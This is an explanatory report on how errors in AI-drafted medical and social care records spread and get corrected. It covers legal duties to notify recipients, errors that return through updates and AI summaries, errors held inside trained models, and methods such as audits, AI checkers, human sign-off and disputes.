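| 7 September | Hospital note | An AI tool drafted it from a recording | The hospital |
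| 8 September | Letter in the GP's file | It came from the hospital | The GP, if the hospital sends a warning |
| 22 September | Referral letter at the sleep clinic | It came from the GP | The clinic, if the GP sends a warning |
| 6 October | Medical report in the insurer's file | It came from the GP | The insurer, if the GP sends a warning |
| 8 October | Insurer's risk score | Perhaps nothing, since the score is only a number | The insurer, if it kept a list of what went into the score |
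| 20 November | AI summary at the sleep clinic | A tool wrote it from the letters on file | The clinic, by correcting the referral letter and making a new summary |

Only the hospital knows that AI wrote the diagnosis, and it may not know that the clinic and the insurer have copies. The GP knows about both copies but believes a hospital doctor made the diagnosis. If the insurer phones the GP to check, the GP will look at the hospital's letter and confirm the diagnosis. The last copy dates from four days after the correction, because the clinic's tool was still reading the old referral letter.

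Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a similar case involving a real patient. A healthy London man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening because his GP practice's record contained an AI summary that falsely listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease. The summary was dated around the time he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, and it also included the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

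An NHS representative told Nolan that a staff member had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The screening invitation was presumably based on that version. Diabetic eye screening is annual, so correcting the GP's record may not stop next year's letter unless somebody also tells the screening service.

### Who the record-keeper has to tell

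Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects an entry to tell each recipient of that entry about the correction, "unless this proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". If the person the entry is about asks who the recipients are, the organisation must tell them. The UK GDPR has the same wording.

Article 19 doesn't define disproportionate effort. Writing to one GP clearly isn't disproportionate, but a hospital that never recorded where it sent its letters might argue that searching for every recipient would be. Accepting that argument would reward the hospital for keeping poor records. The article also doesn't make the hospital check that the GP changed anything. It refers to corrections under Article 16, the right that the woman exercised against the hospital, so a GP who updates the file after a call from the hospital might not realise that the clinic and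 the insurer need to know too. The woman should therefore send the GP her own request.

The duty also covers restriction, a temporary stop on using a disputed entry. She asked the hospital for a restriction on 14 September. If it had agreed within a few days and told the GP, the GP could have left the diagnosis out of the 22 September referral letter. An early warning could prevent copies that somebody would otherwise have to track down.

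In the United States, the duty to pass on a correction depends on the kind of record. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) requires a hospital that accepts an amendment to make reasonable efforts to inform anyone the patient names, and anyone it knows has the information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. Another provider or health insurer covered by HIPAA that receives this notice must amend its own copy. If a hospital refuses to correct an imported allergy entry because a clinic created it, the hospital must still amend its copy once the clinic corrects the entry and notifies the hospital.

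But patients may not know whom to name. They can ask for a list of disclosures from the past six years, though it excludes those made for treatment, payment and the provider's own operations, so it won't show referrals or insurance bills.

Federal agencies have a stricter duty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020), an agency must record the date, nature and purpose of each disclosure outside the agency, along with the recipient's name and address. It must keep this account for at least five years or as long as the record exists, whichever is longer, and tell the listed recipients about any correction or note of a dispute. People can sue for damages if an inadequate account harms them. However, agencies don't have to log internal sharing. One court held that this exemption covered records the tax service passed to its own criminal investigators,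 so a correction could reach another department before it reached those investigators.

Credit bureaus have the weakest duty to notify past recipients of a correction. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a bureau that deletes an entry has to notify a lender that has already seen it only if the person asks and names the lender. This covers lenders that received the report in the past six months and employers that received it in the past two years. The three national bureaus must also run a system that lets furnishers report errors to all of them. But if a bureau deletes a debt because the furnisher never replied to the dispute, the furnisher has found no error to report, and the debt may stay on file at the other two.

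### How a corrected error returns

Many organisations receive regular updates from their suppliers. If the supplier's own file is still wrong, the next update can undo the correction.

A Belgian telephone subscriber asked Proximus, a directory publisher, to leave out his details, and it did. His phone company, Telenet, then sent an update that didn't mark the details as confidential, and Proximus's system automatically put them back. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The controller of personal data is required to take reasonable steps* (2022) reports that a company in this position must inform both the source of the data and the companies it has passed the data to. The case was about withdrawing consent, and the judges treated the request as one for erasure, but the reasoning suits corrections too. If a hospital corrects a wrong allergy entry without telling the clinic that supplies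 its data, it will probably have to correct the entry again.

US credit law has a specific rule against this. Before a bureau puts a deleted item back and notifies the person, the furnisher has to certify that the item is complete and accurate. The bureau must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing. The FTC found that a deleted item had returned within a year for only two of 202 people, but bureaus have had trouble with the rule. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, which Equifax accepted without admitting or denying the findings, explains several ways in which items came back:

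- Equifax normally hid a deleted item but kept a trace of it, so that its software could recognise the item if a furnisher sent it again. Sometimes it erased the item completely, which left nothing to compare new data with.
- The software generally blocked a returning item only if certain fields matched exactly or almost exactly. A debt from a new collector could therefore get through, the same weakness that the CFPB alleges at Experian.
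- Some furnishers could send files that overwrote corrected entries.

When people complained that an item had returned, Equifax typically treated the complaint as if there had never been an earlier dispute. The order requires Equifax to write rules for matching accounts that are probably the same, even when a different furnisher reports them.

Complete deletion therefore isn't always in the person's interest. Someone who wants a false debt to stay off their credit report needs the bureau to keep a hidden record of it. This is another reason for a hospital to keep a withdrawn diagnosis in a restricted history.

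AI summaries also bring errors back, because a summarising tool usually writes each new summary from the documents on file. If the sleep clinic deletes "bipolar disorder" from the summary but leaves it in the referral letter, the next summary may well include it again.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, measured how often AI summaries repeat an unsupported diagnosis from a patient's record. They had one AI model add a possible diagnosis that nothing in the record supported to each of 300 hospital admission records. Another model then summarised each patient's stay, once with the addition and once without it. The false possibility reappeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was an unrelated condition, though this difference could be chance. For five other models,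 the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related conditions and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones.

The summaries almost always kept "possible" or a similar word, but the additions could still cause harm. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the additions to be the kind of unsupported diagnosis the study was meant to test. Seven of the 14 had carried over, and five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Standard scores for summary quality didn't reveal the problem.

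A hospital can't tell from these rates how often its own tool repeats errors. The researchers planted the errors, used records from before AI note-taking, and tested models that anyone can download, not the strongest commercial ones. They also didn't test records that contained a correction. But each planted error was a single cautious remark, and a firm diagnosis repeated in three letters would probably carry over more often.

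### Stored entries, computed values and trained models

The remedy depends on where the error is. An error in a stored entry, such as the diagnosis in the GP's file, is the easiest to fix because somebody can find the entry and replace the text.

A **computed value** has to be recalculated when the data behind it is corrected. Removing the diagnosis from the insurer's file doesn't change the risk score the insurer calculated on 8 October, or the premium it based on that score. The insurer has to recalculate the score and then reconsider the premium.

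The calculation itself can also be wrong. In 2022, Equifax's scoring software measured some periods from a fixed date instead of the current one. According to the CFPB, more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low as a result. Equifax fixed the code on 8 April, but that couldn't change the scores lenders had already bought. A separate fault duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. Equifax fixed that fault four days later but was still removing the duplicates in November.

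Errors are hardest to correct in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most records never end up there. A tool that reads a file to summarise it doesn't normally change its parameters, so correcting the file is enough. But if a hospital or vendor trains a model on old notes, the model may memorise some of their contents, which can't be corrected by editing a line of text.

Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic research and regulators' guidance on this problem in *Models in the dark* and concluded that developers often have no technical means of meeting the GDPR's requirements on rectification and erasure. A developer first has to find out whether the model contains the error. Checking the training data isn't enough, because models memorise some notes and not others. France's CNIL accepts that developers generally can't identify a particular person in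 a model today. *Models in the dark* warns that companies could use this as a loophole.

If the error is in a trained model, the most reliable remedy is to correct the training data and retrain the model from the beginning, which is very expensive. Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argue that the right to erasure gives people a legal basis to insist on this, but the CNIL, France's data protection authority, says a company can in principle refuse because of the cost.

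Machine unlearning alters a trained model to remove the influence of particular data, and it takes less computation than retraining the model from scratch. The developer can then train it on the correct version. However, the methods that are practical to run may leave traces of the old data, and there is no standard way to verify that they worked. Removing a lot of data can badly damage the model's performance. Someone who can compare the model's answers before and after unlearning may also be able to reconstruct the removed data.

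Developers can also filter a model's output, as OpenAI offered to do with the wrong date of birth. But the false data stays in the model, and people have found ways around such filters.

Even a successful correction may fix only one model. Companies adapt and combine each other's models, and they usually know only their immediate suppliers and customers. Graßhoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for the resulting models that the original developer doesn't know about. A developer that runs its model as an online service can update it in one place. If it has given copies to known customers, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell them about the correction, and the CNIL expects it to send them a new version. If anyone can download the model, informing everyone who has a copy is nearly impossible. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. When a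 company must erase data it has made public, the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others who use the data, but the GDPR has no equivalent rule for rectification.

The survey included no experiments, and some of these methods may improve. For now, a hospital is much safer having its tools look up a diagnosis in the record than relying on a model's memory of old notes.

One wrong note probably has little effect on a model trained on millions. But if a note-taking tool often records relatives' illnesses as the patient's own, a risk model trained on its notes could learn false patterns and give wrong scores to people whose records are correct.

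### Records that an organisation can recall

A manufacturer can recall a faulty part if it knows the part's serial number and which cars contain it. Records need much the same information. Each entry should have a stable identifier that stays with it when somebody copies it, a log of everyone who received it, and links from any computed value back to the entries it used. The hospital's record of the false diagnosis might look like this:

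| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | DX-20931 |
| Entry | Bipolar disorder; withdrawn 16 November 2026, replaced by DX-21877 (insomnia) |
| Source | Recording and AI draft of 7 September |
| Sent to | GP practice, 8 September |
| Used in | Clinic letter of 8 September |
| Correction sent | 17 November |
| Recipient confirmed | 19 November |

The GP practice would search its files for DX-20931, find the referral letter and the insurer's report, and pass the notice on. The insurer could then find every score that used the entry. Summaries should be corrected last, because a tool that summarises the letters before they are corrected will repeat the mistake. AI tools would have to keep the identifiers in the summaries they write, which would also help staff check drafts.

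For decades, the Privacy Act has required logs of outside recipients, and Hochschule Pforzheim's *GDPR Requirements* recommends a list of recipients and a way to contact each of them. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, suggests that organisations that run health-record exchange networks can help send out amendments if they track where information went.

A log won't include a diagnosis that a doctor mentions over the phone, and one American court has held that the Privacy Act doesn't require agencies to log conversations. The log is also sensitive, because a list of recipients can reveal that somebody has seen a psychiatrist or applied for insurance. The hospital should restrict access to the log as carefully as access to the notes.

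### Checking that a correction has arrived

A letter from the hospital saying that it has corrected the record proves only that its own copy has changed. The woman can check the others herself:

1. Ask the hospital who received the entry, when it told each of them about the correction, and who confirmed it.
2. Ask the GP the same questions, because the hospital may not know about the clinic or the insurer.
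3. Get a new copy of the record from each recipient. Look for diagnosis codes as well as words, and for related mistakes such as "mood disorder".
4. Ask the insurer for the date on which it recalculated the score, and whether it reconsidered the premium.
5. Ask the clinic to produce a new AI summary after it has corrected the referral letter, and read that summary.
6. Ask whether anyone used the old note to train a model, and if so, who has a copy of that model.
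7. Check again after the next routine update. If the diagnosis has returned, ask which organisation sent it.

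## How record-keepers can find errors before anyone complains

The woman with the false diagnosis can track down the copies of it because she read her note. Most people never read theirs, and a man on a secret list can't see his entry. The record-keeper can open every record it holds and sometimes has the recordings too, but its staff don't have time to listen to them all. It therefore needs quicker checks at several stages, each of which misses some kinds of error.

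### Testing before purchase

A buyer can find a tool's recurring weaknesses before using it for real records by running it live on recordings of conversations like its own and comparing the notes with what people said. Some of the recordings should be of difficult conversations. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use these tools, 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% when the patient had a complex history.

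Notes written by people are a poor standard for scoring an AI note-taking tool. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. All 98 had material discrepancies, averaging about 11 per note in one collection and seven in the other. Their standard was strict, since a concise note can reasonably leave things out. Even so, a buyer should score the tool against the recording of the consultation.

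Accuracy also needs a minimum score. Without one, a vendor can make up for bad notes with a good price or a local office, as the Ontario process allowed. After the Auditor General of Ontario criticised the process, the province's purchasing agency agreed to set minimum scores, but its reply mentions only security and privacy controls, and the agency refused to give accuracy more weight. Two Ontario family doctors who use AI scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that independent verification matters most. They add that journalists caught one approved vendor using testimonials from doctors who don't exist.

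Testing can miss rare errors. A product that makes a serious mistake in 7% of its notes still has about a one in twenty chance of making none in 40 test recordings. The vendor may also change the model after the sale, so the buyer should repeat the test at each update. Forty half-hour recordings take 20 hours to listen to, but the buyer can use the same set for every product.

### Links from statements to their source

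Hopkins recommends linking each key statement in a note to a timestamp or short reference. Abridge, an American AI scribe, already has a similar feature that lets a doctor highlight any part of the note and see the matching passage of the transcript (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026, *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*). This makes fabrications much easier to catch, because an invented remark has no matching passage. It also lets a manager check one alarming sentence in seconds without listening to an hour of audio.

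A link to the transcript doesn't help if the transcript is wrong. In Abridge's own tests, its speech recognition had a word error rate of 12.7%, or roughly one mistake for every eight words. Most of these mistakes are probably harmless, and the software recognised 97% of medical terms. But that figure doesn't cover ordinary words such as "never", and if the transcript drops that word from a mother's account, checking the record requires a link to the audio. Links also don't reveal what the record leaves out, because there is no sentence to click on.

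The vendor has to build the links to the source, so they require little from the record-keeper. They stop working when somebody deletes the source, which happens after 30 days in the health network that Aslim and colleagues studied.

### Sign-off

A careful reader can remove most errors of some kinds. *For the record*, a review of research on medical note-taking tools, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

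Doctors did much worse with fluent AI text in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. The researchers gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained planted errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal properly with the errors, and that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Speech recognition errors often look odd on the page, which may explain much of the difference.

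Review may also get weaker as people get used to a tool. Aslim and colleagues followed 1,868 doctors from May 2024 to November 2025. The doctors left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged and accepted more of it as they gained experience. The researchers think the doctors had learned to structure their conversations better for the tool, but nobody compared the notes with the recordings, so the doctors may instead have been reading less carefully.

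Studies of software engineers who review AI-written code before it goes into use suggest that reviewers come to check less carefully out of habit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that wanted its engineers to double their output. The share of code changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around 50%. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved more AI-written code over time and commented 28% less. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The paper presents reduced effort as a better explanation than justified trust, though trust could explain some of the change.

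A tool that is usually right may be especially likely to produce this habit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The review found no direct test of whether fluent AI text has a similar effect.

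The software could ask the worker to confirm the most important statements individually, rather than rely on a single "approve" button. These might include a diagnosis, a drug or a remark about suicide, and the software could play the relevant audio for each. It should also record who approved the note, how long they had it open and what they changed. Hopkins would log serious corrections as near misses, so that managers can see when staff keep repairing the same fault.

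Managers can test how well staff catch errors by planting some in practice drafts once or twice a year, well away from real files, and counting how many staff find. This is a better test than the number of edits alone, because an unedited note may be correct. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study, the average share of words that doctors changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and 14.9% of the notes had no edits.

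Signing off on each note takes time. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimated that reading 248 AI-written notes would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. Editing takes longer, averaging 4.5 minutes per draft in the simulations covered by *For the record*.

### Keeping the recording

Audits and most other checks are possible only if record-keepers keep the source material the AI worked from. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows a hospital to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Its suggested script has doctors promise patients that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate", but a hospital that does this for every patient will have no recordings to audit the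 notes against.

Recordings contain people's most private conversations and could be stolen, and some clients will say less if they know that the council has years of audio. Keeping recordings for a fixed period is a reasonable compromise. For example, a council could keep them for 90 days, send the client a copy of the note in the first week and accept corrections until day 60, which would leave a month to investigate. It should keep a recording longer if there is a dispute or a court case, or if auditors have chosen the note to check. NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion when they receive an access request.

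Hopkins recommends keeping the AI draft with the final note. The draft takes up almost no space, and keeping it lets the council see later which wording came from the AI and which from the reviewer.

### Random audits

Suppose a council's tool writes 100,000 notes a year. An auditor chooses 300 at random, compares them with their recordings and finds a serious error in six. The estimated error rate is 6 ÷ 300, or 2%, which would mean about 2,000 notes a year with a serious error.

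A different sample of 300 notes would probably have given a slightly different rate. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 700 to 4,300 notes. Halving its width would take a sample about four times as large. A sample of 300 is about as informative for a large council as for a small one, because the total number of notes hardly affects the width of the interval.

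If an auditor checks 300 notes and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, each note has a 99% chance of being error-free, so the chance that all 300 are error-free is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of notes checked gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

A simple random sample will include few of the notes that could do the most harm. The council can take more of these on purpose, provided it corrects for this afterwards:

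| Group | Notes per year | Notes checked | Serious errors found | Estimated bad notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could affect where a child lives | 5,000 | 100 | 4 | 200 |
| Other notes of people whose speech the tool handles badly | 10,000 | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| All other notes | 85,000 | 100 | 1 | 850 |

Adding up the last column gives 1,850 bad notes, or 1.85%. Dividing the 13 errors by 300 would give 4.3%, which is much too high because the sample contains so many difficult notes. A simple random sample of 300 would have included only about 15 notes from the first group and 30 from the second. However, the overall estimate is less precise because the figure of 850 comes from a single error.

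For the second group, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that tools may work less well for people with some accents or regional dialects, people who speak English as a second language, and people with speech disorders. The council can find many of these people's notes through its records of interpreters and language needs.

The auditors have to define a serious error before they start, because the definition strongly affects how many they find. In *One note in three*, an AI model reviewed 1,295 possible errors twice, with the same evidence and settings but different instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes contained an error. A council that changes its definition between two audits therefore can't tell whether its tool has improved.

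Checking the AI draft as well as the filed note shows what share of errors staff catch. If the 300 drafts contained 18 serious errors and the filed notes still contain six of them, staff caught two thirds. Ordinary files don't show this share. The council should choose which notes to check when the tool writes them, so that the recordings survive, but shouldn't tell staff which ones until after sign-off.

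Random audits are good at measuring common errors of every kind, including omissions and misheard words, but they usually miss rare ones. If a tool invents a criminal conviction in one note out of 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a note. Audits also can't detect a neighbour's lie to a social worker, because the recording would match the note.

Listening to the recordings takes the most time. Three hundred one-hour home visits take 300 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. The same number of ten-minute GP appointments takes 50 hours.

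### Automatic checks for contradictions

Software can check every note for contradictions, such as a physical examination recorded during a phone call. It can also flag suspicious gaps for review, such as a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder with no treatment, referral or symptoms, or a report of suicidal thoughts with no follow-up.

These rules take little effort to run and don't need a recording, but they catch only the problems somebody thought of and miss any false statement that fits the rest of the file. If the AI had written that the mother was suicidal and that the social worker had advised her to see her GP, the note would look consistent. Staff will also learn to dismiss the warnings if there are too many false alarms, so each rule needs a trial on old notes first.

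### Review by a second AI model

A second AI model can read every transcript and every note and flag possible errors, which would be too much work for a human team. Vendors already build this into their products. Aslim and colleagues report that Abridge's checker caught 97% of unsupported claims in the company's own tests, compared with 82% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

Those figures are for false statements in the note. Fox and colleagues tested whether AI checkers also detect missing facts. They started with notes that contained every fact on a list drawn from the transcript. They removed one fact from some copies and added or altered something in others, then tried eight simple ways of asking an AI model to score or approve the notes.

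The researchers tested whether a checker could detect the difference by comparing its verdicts on the damaged note and the intact original. Random verdicts would favour the original half the time. Counting ties as half, the eight versions of the checker favoured the original 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it had been omitted. Two versions did somewhat better with a model from a different company, but the gap between omissions and the other errors remained.

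In practice, a hospital has only one version of each note. The simple checkers were nearly useless for finding omissions in this situation. Listing the facts in the transcript first, and then checking the note for each one, worked better:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple scoring method, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
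| Simple yes/no question about support and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 notes have an important omission. The yes/no question would flag about 326 notes, but only 40 of them would have one. The single prompt would flag about 93, and 37 of them would have one. A human reviewer could manage that many, but 63 of the 100 omissions would still get through. The single prompt also cost about a tenth as much per note as checking each fact separately. Both methods failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the conclusion mentioned.

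A hospital shouldn't expect exactly these results, because the simple checkers had no extra time to reason and newer models may do better. The cut-offs from the researchers' test didn't work on notes from commercial scribes, so a buyer has to set its own. The researchers run an AI checker in their own work, so they have an interest in the subject, but they have published the test for others to repeat.

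A checker that reads only the transcript also can't find speech recognition errors, such as the mother's missing "never". Record-keepers could run a second speech recogniser on the audio and have a person listen wherever the two transcripts differ on a name, a drug or a word such as "never". Both recognisers may still make the same mistake, particularly with an accent that neither handles well.

Adding AI reviewers is no substitute for clear instructions. In *One note in three*, adding a second model from another company and a third to break ties changed the measured error rate by only one percentage point compared with using the stricter model alone.

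### Look-back reviews

Once a record-keeper traces an error to a tool, it should look for the same error in other people's records. Suppose the council finds that "Mum disclosed suicidal thoughts" came from a new template with the heading "Risks disclosed". The language model sometimes filled in this heading even when nobody had mentioned a risk. The council should then:

1. stop using the template;
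2. list every note that the tool made with it;
3. check what the notes say under that heading against the recordings, starting with families who have a court case;
4. correct the wrong entries and notify everyone who received them;
5. tell the people concerned.

If 4,000 notes used the template and 600 of them list a risk, staff have 600 passages to check. If the passages link to the audio and each takes two minutes to check, the work takes 20 hours. Without links, staff might have to listen to 600 hour-long recordings. If the recordings are gone, the council can only mark the entries as unverified and ask the workers and families what they remember.

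This works only if each note is labelled with the tool, model version, template and date. The Victorian child protection service had no such labels and had to guess from writing style. Omissions are harder to find because there is no phrase to search for, but the council could run a fact-by-fact check on the transcripts it has kept.

In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that researchers should trace errors that remain after sign-off into later notes, referrals, billing codes and AI summaries. Record-keepers doing a look-back should do the same, because correcting the first note may leave the error in all of these.

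### When to tell the person

The GDPR requires record-keepers to correct inaccurate data, but it has no general rule that they must tell the person about an error they found and corrected themselves. However, an organisation must tell somebody about a security breach, such as a care note sent to a stranger, if the breach is likely to put that person at high risk. In England, a duty of candour requires health and care providers to tell patients about certain incidents that cause significant harm. A false allergy entry that led to harmful treatment could count, while one that a nurse corrected the same afternoon probably wouldn't. If an incorrect entry is already in evidence in a family court case, the council has to correct it there, so the parents will find out.

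A record-keeper should often tell people about an error in their records even when the law doesn't require it. The woman with the false diagnosis may be the only person who knows that her insurer raised her premium that month, and she may also know of copies that the hospital never logged. But telling everybody about every wrong date would waste time and worry people needlessly. A sensible rule is to tell them if the error was serious, if somebody acted on it or if it left the organisation.

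### Sending people a copy of each new entry

The record-keeper could also send people each new AI-written entry without waiting for a request, while they still remember the meeting and the recording still exists. They can notice a missing "never" that a second AI model would miss because it relies on the transcript. Patients already catch mistakes when they read their doctors' notes, as the survey by Bell and colleagues showed, but most people have never had a care note to read.

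The copy should be short and in ordinary language, with the actual note attached in case the plain version introduces a new error. The council's message might read:

> An AI tool drafted this note from the recording of our visit on 3 March, and your social worker checked it. The note says you have had thoughts of suicide. If this or anything else is wrong or missing, please reply or phone us by 2 May. We will delete the recording on 1 June unless you ask us to keep it.

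Some entries shouldn't go out this way. A letter about domestic abuse could put a woman in danger if her partner opens it, and a note may contain what a neighbour said in confidence. The council will also need staff to handle the replies. If it sends 100,000 notes a year and 5% of people respond, it will get 5,000 replies, although many will take only a minute each.

The council must not treat an unanswered letter as proof that the note is right. Many people won't open the letter, and some will be afraid to object. Counting their silence as agreement will leave the people least able to respond worse off than before.

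### Official guidance and what binds

Health services have the most detailed guidance, but much of it is advice:

| What organisations should do | Where it comes from | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep personal data accurate and correct errors | GDPR and UK GDPR | Yes |
| Assess clinical safety before using a digital product | NHS standards DCB0129 for suppliers and DCB0160 for buyers | Yes, in the NHS in England |
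| Register the tool as a medical device | UK medical device law | Only if the tool has a medical purpose |
| Check every note before filing it, and label AI-assisted letters | NHS England | The checking supports a legal duty of accuracy; the label is good practice |
| Audit notes regularly, using data collected independently of the manufacturer | NHS England | No, it is guidance |
| Secure contract rights to monitor and audit the tool, including when the model changes | NHS England | Only once the contract includes them |

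The NHS standards don't cover a council's child protection team, but the UK GDPR does. Archives focus on whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. State Records of South Australia tells agencies to declare when they have used AI to create a document, and to store AI-generated content in proper records systems so that they can investigate mistakes. Agencies there must by law look after official records, but the advice on declaring AI use is guidance.

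According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), guidance published by the UK's medical devices regulator in July 2026 confirms that some note-taking tools that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review don't count as medical devices. Medical device law requires manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents to the regulator, but these duties don't cover the exempt tools. Hospitals can choose from a national list of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete. A hospital's own audit may therefore be the only independent check of whether an exempt tool's notes are right.

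## How much oversight do disputes provide?

Checking records takes staff time, so managers may want to leave it to the people the records are about. The organisation has to answer their disputes anyway, and people know things about their own lives that auditors don't. Their right to object doesn't depend on how many errors it uncovers. A mother deserves an answer about a false report of suicidal thoughts even if her complaint never improves anyone else's file. But a council that relies on disputes to keep its records accurate needs to know how many errors it finds this way.

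### The case for contestability

The American law professor Danielle Citron made an early case for using disputes to improve whole systems. Her 2008 article *Technological Due Process* is about government software that cut off people's benefits or put them on no-fly lists. People could sometimes get a hearing, but the notices they received explained little, and hearing officers tended to trust the computer. An expert could have shown what was wrong with the software. But American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government, and Citron thought they would probably find an expert too expensive to require.

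Citron objected that this test includes the whole cost of the expert but only a tiny part of the benefit. Suppose an expert charges $30,000 to find a programming mistake that cost one family $2,000 in benefits. For that family's case alone, the expert costs more than the mistake. But if the same mistake has affected 1,000 families, finding it is worth $2 million, and once programmers have fixed it, the system decides later cases correctly at almost no extra cost. By contrast, a school that holds a hearing for a suspended pupil would have to pay for another hearing when it suspends the next pupil.

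This argument works well for a fault that repeats, such as a note template that prompts the language model to invent risks, but less well for a speech recogniser that missed the word "never" in a noisy kitchen, because correcting that note doesn't prevent the next mistake. Citron didn't want agencies to rely on disputes even for the simpler software of 2008. She proposed testing the software on hypothetical cases before launch and after every policy change, since this is cheaper than discovering its flaws one person at a time. A 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy similarly argues that testing and error rates should be central to due process, partly because appeal courts find it hard to correct mistakes.

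Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend the individual right more strongly in *The Right to Contest AI*. Many American proposals for regulating AI rely on system-wide measures such as audits, but Kaminski and Urban also want people to have a right to contest AI decisions. They classify such rights by whether the law sets precise rules or general standards, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also a result. A 30-day deadline for answering a dispute is a precise rule about procedure. A duty to delete whatever the organisation can't verify also determines the result.

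*Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) proposed "contestability by design", which means planning for challenges while building a system. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that Almada's minimum requirement is that users and third parties can get a human to intervene. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with American officials, technology companies and advocates, recommended that an agency be able to reproduce any decision that someone challenges. AI note-taking tools may not meet this standard, because a language model can write two different notes from the same recording. Keeping the original draft is a good substitute for being able to reproduce it.

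Several writers warn that an explanation alone doesn't make a decision contestable. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists ways a challenge can fail, such as when the explanation comes without evidence or the appeal body has no clear criteria. A mother has an explanation without evidence if she receives a leaflet about how the council's AI tool works but not the recording of her visit. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, found that standard explanations of machine-learning decisions can reveal errors in similar cases but don't give people enough grounds to overturn the decisions in their own. If a lender tells a man that he would have got the loan with £2,000 more income, he can check whether it has his income right, but not whether £2,000 should have made the difference.

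### From 500 errors to 14 corrections

Suppose a council's AI tool writes 25,000 notes a year, each about a different person, and 500 of them contain a serious error. The table follows those 500 people through the steps of a dispute. The last column shows how many errors the council would correct if everyone got through that step and the other rates stayed the same.

| Step | Assumed rate | People remaining | Corrections if this rate were 100% |
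|---|---|---|---|
| The council tells them about the record | 40% | 200 | 36 |
| They read it | 30% | 60 | 47 |
| They notice the error | 60% | 36 | 24 |
| They dispute it | 50% | 18 | 28 |
| The dispute succeeds | 79% | 14 | 18 |

The council corrects about 14 of the 500 errors, or 3%. The share is this small because it is the product of five rates, none of which looks unreasonably low by itself.

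The 79% is the share of people in the FTC's credit-report study who got at least one change (206 of 262). It is a high estimate, because they had expert help and the study counted partial corrections. If half of the disputes succeeded, as with the amendment requests in Michigan, the council would correct nine errors. But some people in both studies were probably disputing entries that were true, so disputes about real errors may succeed more often than these figures suggest. The other rates are illustrative.

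Reading the note is the step with the most room to improve in this example because it has the lowest rate. Better handling of disputes could correct only four more errors, since most people never dispute anything. If the council sent everyone a copy of their note and 60% read it, it would correct about 71 errors. If everyone read their note, it would correct about 119, which is still less than a quarter of the total. If the law lets the council withhold the notes, nobody reads them and no errors are corrected, however fairly the council treats disputes.

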